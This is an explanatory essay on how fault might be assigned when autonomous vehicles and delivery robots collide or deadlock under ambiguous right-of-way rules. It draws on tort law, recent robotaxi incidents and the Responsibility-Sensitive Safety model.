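# Assigning fault when autonomous agents collide under ambiguous right-of-way norms

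## What makes a right-of-way rule ambiguous, and what does fault mean for a machine?

*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) defines right of way, roughly, as a preferential right to use a certain space at a certain time. It follows that there is no right of way to assign until two parties want the same space. Road junctions are the familiar case, but the same problem arises with a place in a stock exchange's queue or a file that two programs want to edit. Right-of-way norms are the rules, written or customary, on who goes first. More and more of the parties they govern are autonomous agents, meaning machines or programs that choose their own actions. When two agents collide, someone has to decide whose fault it was. This is hardest when the norm is ambiguous, meaning that competent agents could read it in more than one way.

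Suppose two driverless cars from different companies come to a four-way stop in California, one heading north and the other east. They stop at almost the same time. The northbound car's log records that it stopped 0.2 seconds before the other car, but the eastbound car's log records the opposite order. Each car relies on its own log and pulls out. They collide in the middle of the intersection, and a passenger in the northbound car breaks a wrist.

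Under the *California Driver's Handbook*, the DMV's official guide for drivers, the first car to arrive goes first, and in a tie the car on the right goes. The northbound car is on the eastbound car's right, so it goes first in a tie, but the eastbound car goes first if it arrived earlier. Priority therefore seems to depend on a fifth of a second's difference in arrival. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code instead requires the car on the left to yield when two vehicles *enter* the junction at the same time, regardless of which stopped first. These two cars pulled out together, so on the statute's wording the eastbound car should have waited even if it did arrive first. A court would presumably apply the statute, but it would be harsh to call an engineer careless merely for coding the handbook's version.

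### Four kinds of ambiguity

The example is mainly a dispute over facts. Both companies can accept that the first car to arrive goes first and still disagree about which car arrived first. The same kind of dispute arises in a market when two trading programs with separate clocks each record their own order as the earlier one. Some norms make such disputes more likely because they depend on a judgement. In California, a driver turning left must yield to any approaching vehicle close enough to be dangerous, and two agents with different models of braking will disagree about which vehicles are that close.

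Section 21800 covers only two vehicles, so the same junction has no rule when more arrive together. If four arrive at once, one on each approach, and each yields to the car on its right, none of them moves, and nothing in the section breaks the deadlock. Parking lots are a more ordinary example of the gap. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy* holds that where no more specific criterion applies, most human drivers treat a contested space as belonging to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily. That works tolerably among people who watch one another, but two software agents with access to the same unlocked file may well follow the same principle and overwrite each other's work.

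Right-of-way is sometimes ambiguous because two rules conflict. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo, on what to do behind a stopped delivery truck. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as a human would. Another company could program its cars to wait, and each company could cite a rule to support its choice.

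Such conflicts are common enough that *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes searching traffic regulations for them with model-checking software, which tests a formal description of a system for contradictions. Resolving the conflicts is harder. People use common sense, and the paper suggests replacing it with a ranking of rules that changes with the situation, since no single ranking would work everywhere. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a prototype, based on the UK Highway Code, that does use one fixed ranking: a police officer directing traffic overrides a temporary sign, which overrides a permanent sign, which overrides the everyday rules. But where two of the Code's "should" rules conflict, the car may follow either one, or neither. Two cars could therefore choose differently and collide without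 either breaking the Code as the prototype implements it.

Finally, right-of-way can be ambiguous even when the written rule is clear, because drivers don't follow it. *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, describes a 2009 test in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it waited for the human drivers to stop completely and they kept inching forward. By 2015 Google had programmed the car to inch forward too. Donald Norman, who directed a design laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, said in the same article that driverless cars have to learn the right amount of aggression, which "depends on the culture". A decade later, Bindley describes a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop that pulled out alongside the car next to it, apparently to avoid waiting its turn. If a car with the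 2009 programming meets one with the 2025 programming, they can't use eye contact to settle who goes first, as human drivers do. If they collide, one company can cite the handbook and the other can cite how people actually drive.

A driver with priority, however, must still try to avoid a collision. The California DMV tells drivers never to assume that others will yield, and to give up their own right of way when that will help prevent a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) states the same principle as "right of way is given, not taken". Under this principle, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction against a red light, if it has enough distance to do so. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) builds some of this into a driving program by treating certain priorities as absolute and others as relative. A car facing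 a red light has absolutely low priority, whereas a car going straight on green has only a relative advantage over one that is turning. So even if a judge settled which car at the four-way stop had priority, that car might still share the fault, because it could have braked when the other one moved.

### Cause, blame, fault and liability

Suppose investigators establish that the two cars stopped at exactly the same moment, so the eastbound car should have waited. Four things can still be true of each car, and in everyday talk people use "responsibility" for all of them without distinguishing them.

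Causal responsibility is how far an agent's action contributed to the outcome, whether or not the action was wrong. Here the two cars bear it equally, because there would have been no crash if either had stayed put. The northbound car's priority does not change that.

Blameworthiness is how far an agent deserves blame, given what it believed or should have believed and what it would have had to sacrifice to avoid the harm. This is close to Friedenberg and Halpern's account in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019). They measure how much more likely the agent thought the harm was under its chosen action than under an alternative, then reduce the blame according to how much the agent would have had to give up by choosing the alternative. Someone who could have prevented an accident only by dying gets little or no blame. They also let the judge substitute the beliefs the agent ought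 to have had, since a drunk driver may sincerely think it is safe to drive. If the eastbound car's software estimated a 1% chance that the other car would move, the eastbound car is hardly blameworthy by that estimate. If any competent system would have estimated 30% in a near tie, it is much more blameworthy, because waiting two seconds would have been a very small sacrifice. Friedenberg and Halpern express this account as a formula, but warn that it captures at best one of the ways people use the word "blame".

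Fault is a failure to act as one should have, which helped to cause a harm. The law distinguishes it from blameworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains that a person can be at fault in a civil suit without being morally blameworthy, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have done, and being unable to meet it is no excuse. A newer edition gives the leading case, in which a farmer heard that his hayrick might catch fire, tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. The eastbound car may be in the same position. Perhaps its sensors cannot separate two arrivals less than half a second apart, and its software did as well as it could with the data it had, but a careful driver who could not tell who was first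 would have waited.

This objective standard suits machines in one respect, because a court can apply it without deciding whether a car can deserve blame. It leaves open whether to compare the car with a careful human driver or with a good driving program, and the two may behave quite differently at a near tie.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm, does not always depend on fault. The northbound car could have driven perfectly but had a seat belt with a hidden flaw that no reasonable inspection would have caught. If that flaw caused a passenger to suffer a fracture instead of a bruise, the belt's maker could owe the passenger money without being at fault in the ordinary sense.

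### Negligence, strict liability and comparative fault

Negligence is careless conduct that injures someone, and the test is whether the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, stresses that the law does not require perfect behaviour. Economists make the test more exact by calling a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, which is the cost of the injury multiplied by its probability. If pulling out in a near tie carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20,000 crash, the expected loss is $20, and waiting two seconds plainly costs less. Many legal theorists doubt that reasonableness can be reduced to this calculation.

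Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts blasting with dynamite, where the duty is not to injure anyone, with driving, where negligence applies and the duty is only not to injure anyone carelessly. Economists expect both rules to produce the same worthwhile precautions, since a strictly liable party also saves money by preventing any accident that is cheap to prevent. The two rules differ in who pays for the accidents that still happen.

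Under comparative fault, each party bears the loss in proportion to its share of the fault. The Supreme Court of California adopted this rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), a right-of-way case. Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic. A taxi came over a hill at about 30 miles an hour, too fast for the place, went through the junction on a yellow light and struck her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li recovered nothing under the old all-or-nothing rule. The higher court replaced that rule with one under which a driver with 40% of the fault recovers 60% of her losses. It chose the "pure" form, which allows even a driver with most of the fault to recover something.

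The Supreme Court of California later extended the idea to dividing damages among several wrongdoers, the position the two car companies would be in if the injured passenger sued both. The shares need not track fault in the strict sense. In a 1978 case before the same court, the jury's form had used "fault" for both the 80% assigned to the supermarket chain Safeway, which was negligent and strictly liable, and the 20% assigned to the manufacturer Nest-Kart, which was only strictly liable.

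There is no agreed method for setting the percentages, either. In the UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a 13-year-old had stepped out from behind a school bus into the path of a car doing 50 miles an hour at dusk. The trial judge put her share of the responsibility at 90%, the first appeal court at 70%, and the Supreme Court, by three votes to two, at 50%. British courts separately weigh the causal force and the blameworthiness of each party's conduct, and the majority accepted that no division is demonstrably correct. The judges had no serious dispute about who had right of way, and an ambiguous norm adds that disagreement to the one about shares.

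### Why "the agent's fault" is shorthand

Nobody can collect damages from a car. In *Li*, the injured driver sued both the taxi's driver and the company that employed him, but a driverless taxi has no driver to sue. Police have had a similar problem. When officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, the company apologised through the car's speaker. Bindley reports that police could not then cite a car without a driver, though a change in the law was coming.

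"The agent's fault" therefore means that the agent did something a careful agent would not have done, and that some person or company may have to answer for it. That may be the operator (the person or company that runs the agent), the maker or the owner. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts dates the rule to 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presents it as a guardrail that will still work as the technology changes. The rule does not make the defendant automatically liable. A company may still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or offer evidence of someone else's comparative fault. The eastbound car's company could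 not argue that the car acted on its own, but it could blame the northbound car's company.

The shorthand also obscures whether the law should judge the car's manoeuvre or the company's engineering. A carefully engineered car can still make a bad manoeuvre. If courts consider only whether the company took reasonable care in design and testing, the passenger may recover nothing for a mistake that would have made a human driver liable. If they judge the manoeuvre as though a person had been driving, the company pays for some errors that no reasonable testing would have found, which is close to strict liability.

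### What assigning fault is for

A court or legislature should choose from these partly according to its purpose. If the purpose is compensation, the passenger should be paid soon by someone who has the money, and a long argument over 0.2 seconds only delays that. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes thought in 1881 that lawsuits compensate victims very badly, since so much of the money goes on litigation and a victim gets nothing unless the injurer did wrong and can afford to pay. New Zealand has replaced negligence suits for personal injury with public insurance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

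To deter collisions, the loss should fall on a party that skipped a worthwhile precaution, so that it takes the precaution next time. If both companies skipped the two-second wait, both should bear part of the loss. A division that looks fair may not deter. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that under the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a total among several contributors, an agent can switch to better behaviour and receive more blame. Some legal philosophers, including Ernest Weinrib, think the injurer owes the victim because of what the one did to the other, and that any deterrence or compensation is a side effect.

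Engineers want to know what to repair, and the fault may lie with neither party. In the four-way-stop crash, the problem could be that the two fleets had no common clock and no way to signal to each other. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates this inquiry from blame. Section 61, which the published text marks as not yet in force, tasks inspectors with understanding and reducing risks from automated vehicles, and establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". The two inquiries can have different answers even in a simple rear-end collision. When a human driver ran into the back of a braking Google test car in 2015, Google blamed human error but noted in its own report that the software, left alone, might have braked less hard and given the car behind more room.

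## What has happened when driverless vehicles and robots got in each other's way?

When autonomous vehicles have got in each other's way, they have mostly touched at walking pace or stopped nose to nose, usually without hurting anyone. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on who was at fault. The evidence is largely bystanders' videos, company statements and short federal crash reports, which sometimes conflict.

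### Cars from the same fleet

In early December 2025, two empty Waymo robotaxis bumped into each other at the end of a dead-end street in San Francisco. Landymore reports in *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo* that, according to Waymo, both cars were making multi-point turns to get out. A third Waymo on the street could not get past them, and a man who had just driven out of his garage was stuck behind it. Someone who appeared to be a Waymo employee finally got into one of the cars and backed it away manually.

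California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to back up on a road until they can do so with reasonable safety. When two cars are turning round in the same few metres, that rule applies to both and gives neither priority. It is also unclear what happened, because the video that spread online shows only the aftermath. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, describes one car as apparently pulling out of a driveway, in which case it would normally have had to yield. Waymo owned both cars, so nobody had much reason to establish which was at fault.

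Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University whom Zhou quotes, thinks the incident exposed a weakness in how driverless cars deal with one another. Each car follows rigid rules to keep itself safe and can't use eye contact to work out who goes first. His explanation fits cars from different companies better than it fits the dead end, where both cars belonged to Waymo. The company could in principle have had them share their plans or given one of them priority.

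Two Waymo cars had also collided earlier, on 30 July 2025, in a parking lot at Phoenix's airport. *Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot* (Juurikas, 2025) describes a video of the crash, and there were reportedly no passengers. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11424*, which appears to be the federal report on the same crash, gives a speed of 5 mph. One car had reversed out of its stall and stopped, ready to pull forward, when the two collided. A driver backing out of a stall is usually expected to wait for traffic in the aisle, but a driver in the aisle is expected not to hit a stationary car. Which duty matters more depends on how long the first car had been stopped. Waymo confirmed the collision and, according to LatestLY, said it was investigating the cause.

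Waymo's cars have also blocked one another without touching. Zhou describes a video from November 2024 in which two of them were stuck behind an Amazon van in San Francisco, while a third, coming the other way, had stopped partway past the van with a fourth behind it. In April 2024, six Waymos blocked an entrance to Highway 101, and human drivers had to get out and move traffic cones to get past.

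Warehouses avoid much of this by having one controller assign priority. In the British grocer Ocado's automated warehouses, a central system routes the robots across a shared grid, so they do not have to work out among themselves who goes first. They can still collide when something breaks. In July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. A collision in such a system is more a matter of engineering than of right of way, because either the controller assigned conflicting paths or a robot failed to follow its path, and one company holds all the logs.

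### Vehicles with different owners

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo turning right at a Los Angeles junction hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot. According to Waymo's report to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9560*, the Waymo had a green light and the robot had a steady don't-walk signal. The robot stopped partway across. The Waymo began its turn, the robot started moving again, and they made contact at 4 mph.

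On that account the robot seems to be at fault, but the report omits what the signal showed when the robot *entered* the crosswalk. California allows a pedestrian who has already started crossing to finish after the signal changes. If the robot entered lawfully, and if a sidewalk robot counts as a pedestrian for this purpose, it may have been right to keep going. The report comes from one of the two parties, and TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) notes that the video does not clearly show the robot running a red light.

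The accounts also differ about the robot's pause. According to the federal report, the robot stopped in the leftmost lane. According to TechCrunch's description of the video, it had reached the far kerb, backed up a little to line up with the ramp, and started forward again. A driver may think a stopped robot is yielding when it is only realigning itself. The federal report also lists damage to both machines, while TechCrunch reported none.

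Serve confirmed that a remote human supervisor had control of the robot at the time, which was its standard practice at crossings. Part of the fault, if there was any, might therefore belong to a person. TechCrunch asked both companies how they would settle liability for a more damaging crash and got no concrete answer, though they had been in touch about avoiding another one. (Who would pay is a matter for the law of liability, which has its own difficulties.)

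Two years later, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox, the box-shaped robotaxi made by an Amazon subsidiary, blocked one another in Austin, Texas. Herger posted the video on 26 October 2026 in *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026). *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, gives the fullest account. The Waymo and the Zoox met head on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and the Cybercab got caught up in it. According to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept inching forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room. The Cybercab went back and forth several times without clearing the way.

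Texas law requires drivers who meet head on to keep right and leave each other half of the road, or as much of it as they can. That rule is little help where only one car fits, because every driver has the same duty. As 快科技 points out, each company's software relied on its own sensors and could not negotiate with the others. The Waymo's inching and the Cybercab's reversing could each have worked if the other vehicles had responded as that car's software predicted. There was no collision, so there was no loss to divide, and it is hard to say that any of the three did something a careful driver would not have done.

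Such meetings are likely to become more common. According to 快科技, Austin is the only city in the world where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all run robotaxis. Waymo has offered paid rides there since March 2025 and has about 250 cars, Zoox arrived in March 2026, and Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public on 4 September. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports another standoff barely a week after the first video. A passenger in a Cybercab said that a Waymo had turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car, while a second Waymo came up behind. The norm was clear this time, and if the passenger's account is right, the first Waymo broke it by being on the wrong side of the road. The Cybercab still could not leave, because the second Waymo, which may have done nothing wrong, kept it from backing up.

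In February 2026 a rider in a driverless Tesla, also in Austin, had posted a video of a Waymo turning onto the road and apparently crossing the yellow lines. Benzinga's *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* reports that the rider credited the Tesla with avoiding a crash. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The cases reported in 2026 between different companies' robotaxis are standoffs and close calls, and none seems to be a well-documented collision.

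Satellite operators face a similar problem, with even fewer rules about who should give way. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Neither operator was obliged to move, and the two had been discussing the approach by email. SpaceX later said that a bug in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing that the risk had risen. Starlink satellites can now dodge automatically, which makes them harder for other operators to predict. If two spacecraft both move without coordination, the second manoeuvre can undo the first. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its crewed space station had twice manoeuvred to avoid Starlink satellites, and that on the second occasion the satellite was manoeuvring continuously and China did not know its strategy. The United States replied that neither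 approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo designs its cars to do that. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

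The trouble came from an extra precaution that Waymo had introduced early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. At some junctions where the traffic lights were out, a car would send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. The worker advises the car but does not drive it. These checks had worked well enough in smaller outages.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and the remote staff fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at already congested junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

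Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of a stop that a car could not end without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it by hand in the rest. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo notes that the total may include cars held up by ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving, so dividing it by 7,000 would not give a failure rate. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this looks like a count of stops, since it is nearly twice the number of cars Waymo had in the area.

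The consequences were more serious than in any of the standoffs. By SFCTA's account, at least three Waymos directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

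The rule was clear, but it was uncertain whether a particular signal was really out and whether it was safe to enter a junction where probably few of the human drivers were taking turns properly. A car that waits for advice in that situation is behaving defensibly, and hardly anyone would have noticed if only one had done so. But the blackout caused many cars to need advice at once, and they all depended on the same remote staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That assessment puts the fault with the company's planning, which a court could easily miss if it looked only at one car's manoeuvre at one junction.

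Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff, but Waymo blamed the backlog. Either way, it was foreseeable that many traffic lights would fail together. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that this was not an edge case because California loses power all the time.

Waymo's two main changes since then are an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address in its rulemaking. At a city hearing in March, it apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose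 how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. Nobody seems to have made a formal finding of fault.

Stopping has also caused trouble for Waymo outside emergencies. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and the reviewers attributed most of the 78 to human error. Where a Waymo had plausibly contributed, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto Highway 101, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it safely. The fifth also missed it but hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and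 the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

The review asked the law professor Bryant Walker Smith about a crash in which another vehicle hit a Waymo stopped in a no-stopping zone. He suggested asking whether stopping there was lawful and whether a taxi would stop there. The two questions can easily have opposite answers, and the second is in effect an appeal to custom.

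### A clear rule and a misread signal

A robot can also cause harm when the rule is clear and undisputed. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. The transport company said up to nine people were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

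Nobody claims that the robot in Tallinn had the right to cross. A recording would nearly settle the matter, leaving only questions about Starship's testing and perhaps the design of the junction. In the Los Angeles collision, people might still argue about what the robot should have done once it was in the road, even with a full recording of the signal. The dispute in Tallinn was about what happened after the accident. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* that a transport official said the robot had left the scene, which might be an offence. Starship answered that its data showed the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The Machine Record lists no court or regulator's document on the case.

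### What the crash reports leave out

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of driverless vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports are the main public record, but they are a poor guide to fault. The form covers the vehicle, the automation, the damage and what happened, but has no entry for who was to blame. The agency collects the reports to find safety defects. The company writes the narrative itself, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that a company must file whether or not it has verified the information.

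The reporting rules also leave out many clashes over right of way. A standoff without contact is not a crash, and NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Since June 2025, a company need not report a minor collision if it expects the damage to be $1,000 or less and another vehicle struck its own. If two companies' cars scraped bumpers and each company sincerely believed the other's car had struck its own, neither would have to report it.

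When two companies are involved in a more serious crash, generally only one has to report it, unless the other has materially different information. This spares the agency duplicate reports, but the public may see only one company's account. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts almost everything important from its reports, including the description of what happened. China, where robotaxis also operate on a large scale, publishes no crash data.

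A collision within one fleet leaves even less of a record, because the two cars have the same owner, so neither side sues and no insurer disputes the percentages of fault. Waymo (2025) mentions a single federal report that covered a crash between two of its own cars, one of them parked. Two cars from one fleet can also be in the same crash without having been in conflict. On 16 November 2026, four vehicles, two of them Waymos, crashed in Phoenix and three people went to hospital. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, both Waymos were stopped at an intersection when a speeding vehicle hit one and pushed it into the other.

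## Can right of way be written precisely enough that fault is always clear?

Fuller crash reports would show more of what each car did, but someone would still have to decide what it should have done. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to define that mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the duty to take reasonable care into limits on how a car may accelerate, brake and steer when another car is too close. If a crash follows, whichever car broke those limits is responsible.

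RSS works well for two cars in one lane, provided both companies use the same parameter values. At a junction, it requires a prior rule for which car has priority, and in many right-of-way disputes the parties disagree about that rule.

### From safe distance to fault

In a single lane, the car behind has to leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. RSS sets the minimum gap at

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

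where

- $d_{\min}$ is the gap between the rear car's front end and the front car's rear end
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- $\rho$ is the response time, which is how long the rear car may take before it starts to brake
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least it must then brake
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest the front car may brake
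- $[\;]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, in the worst case where it was speeding up when the front car braked. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

A similar formula gives the minimum sideways distance. The situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, since cars side by side in their own lanes don't endanger each other. A car's required action, called its "proper response", then depends on which distance became too short last. If the gap ahead did, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to react and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the sideways distance did, the car moving across must stop moving sideways. A driver who cuts in recklessly can therefore be responsible for being hit from behind.

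The other car can still be partly at fault. It must brake or swerve if doing so would avoid the crash without causing another one. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder. If the passenger's account of the wrong-lane Waymo in Austin is accurate, the Waymo would have had the duty to brake harder.

### One gap, two verdicts

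Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, about 34 mph. A bold company gives its car a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 m/s² and braking of at least 6 m/s². A cautious company uses 1 second, 3 m/s² and 4 m/s². Both companies assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

| | Bold company | Cautious company |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 15 m/s during the response time | 7.5 m | 15.0 m |
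| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| Braking distance | 21.3 m | 40.5 m |
| Less the front car's stopping distance | −14.1 m | −14.1 m |
| Required gap | about 15 m | about 43 m |

The common advice to stay two seconds behind would give 30 m, so neither company is being absurd.

Now suppose that one car is following another at a distance of 25 m when a tree falls across the road and the front car hits it, stopping almost on the spot. The follower has no room to swerve. It reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², its maximum, but it needs just over 26 m to stop, so it hits the front car at about 4 m/s.

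The follower did nothing wrong under the bold company's settings, because it left 10 m more than it needed to and responded in time. Under the cautious company's settings, it was 18 m too close and should have been braking long before the tree fell. Even a perfect recording of the crash would not settle whether the follower was at fault. Under the bold settings, the front car also, oddly, broke the 8 m/s² limit, because it slowed faster than that when it hit the tree.

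### Why everyone needs the same rules

RSS includes a theorem that if no views are blocked, at least one of the cars in any collision failed to make its proper response. The proof starts from two cars at a safe distance. They cannot collide without first getting into a dangerous situation, and if both respond properly, they get out of it or stop before they touch. The same is true of every later dangerous situation.

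Having to respond to one car doesn't excuse failing to respond to another, either. A car works out its response to each nearby car separately and follows the strictest, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the responses so that they never conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time.

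The theorem depends on shared settings because $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ limits how hard the front car may brake and also determines how hard a stop the rear car must be ready for. Suppose the bold company's car follows at its minimum distance of 15 m, but the front car's maker allows braking at 10 m/s². The front car stops in a little over 11 m, so the follower has about 26 m in which to stop, but in the worst case it needs 29 m. The cars then collide even though each has followed its own maker's rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, compares its principles to contracts that every road user should follow, but says that human drivers will often break them.

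*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing every new car against the same reference car isn't enough. In its model of a line of cars, two designs can each be safe both in front of and behind the reference car, but one that brakes gently will still run into one that brakes hard.

They found the same thing in a simulated warehouse with 256 robot designs that differed only in which nearby cells a robot checked before moving. Only 38 of the designs could share the warehouse with copies of themselves, and the largest group of designs that could all work together had five members. Any robot that yielded to its left would eventually collide with one that yielded to its right. Each habit is a convention, one of several ways to settle who goes first, and it works only if every robot follows it. Nothing is wrong with either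 robot by itself, so it would be hard to call one of them at fault unless someone had chosen the convention beforehand.

Li and colleagues propose that a regulator choose it indirectly, by publishing reference agents for developers to test against. The choice of reference agents can greatly change which designs are safe to admit. In the group of five robots, when the reference set started with one robot, adding a particular second robot made all five safe to admit, whereas adding a different one made only the two reference robots safe. Passing the test must also require more than avoiding collisions with the reference agents. In the line of cars, a new design must brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car and, with one exception, stop in no more distance than the slowest-stopping one.

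### A blocked view and no clear culprit

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe a case in which no car is clearly at fault under RSS. A yellow car follows a red car on a highway at the same speed and a safe distance. A blue car is stopped further ahead, where the yellow car can't see it. The red car swerves at the last moment, but the yellow car has traffic beside it and hits the blue car.

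If the yellow car were to blame for not allowing for a hidden obstacle, a car travelling at 30 m/s would always have to stay about 45 m behind the car in front, even with strong brakes. Ordinary highway drivers often keep much less. RSS therefore lets the yellow car assume that the red car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead, so the yellow car is not responsible. The red car broke the rules but was not in the collision, and the three authors say it is unclear whether one can blame it.

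They also prove that if *every* car complies, no collision happens even with blocked views. So in any collision at least one car has broken a rule, but that car may not have touched anything. I suspect this would puzzle a court less than a mathematician, since careless driving can injure people without contact. The Waymo that stopped on Highway 101 was in a similar position when a car swerved around it and hit a pickup truck. A counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the red car had braked in time, would also count against the red car.

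### Junctions where priority is in dispute

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that distances measured along a lane are not enough at intersections or roundabouts. In these places, RSS treats one route as having priority. A car on the other route must be able to stop before it enters the shared area. If it can, the car with priority may drive normally.

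The principle that right of way is given, not taken, also applies to pedestrians. A car must brake for a pedestrian who steps out against a red signal while the car is still at a safe distance, but it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when it is too close. In the Los Angeles collision between a Waymo and a delivery robot, the Waymo's green light would therefore matter less than how much room it had when the robot moved.

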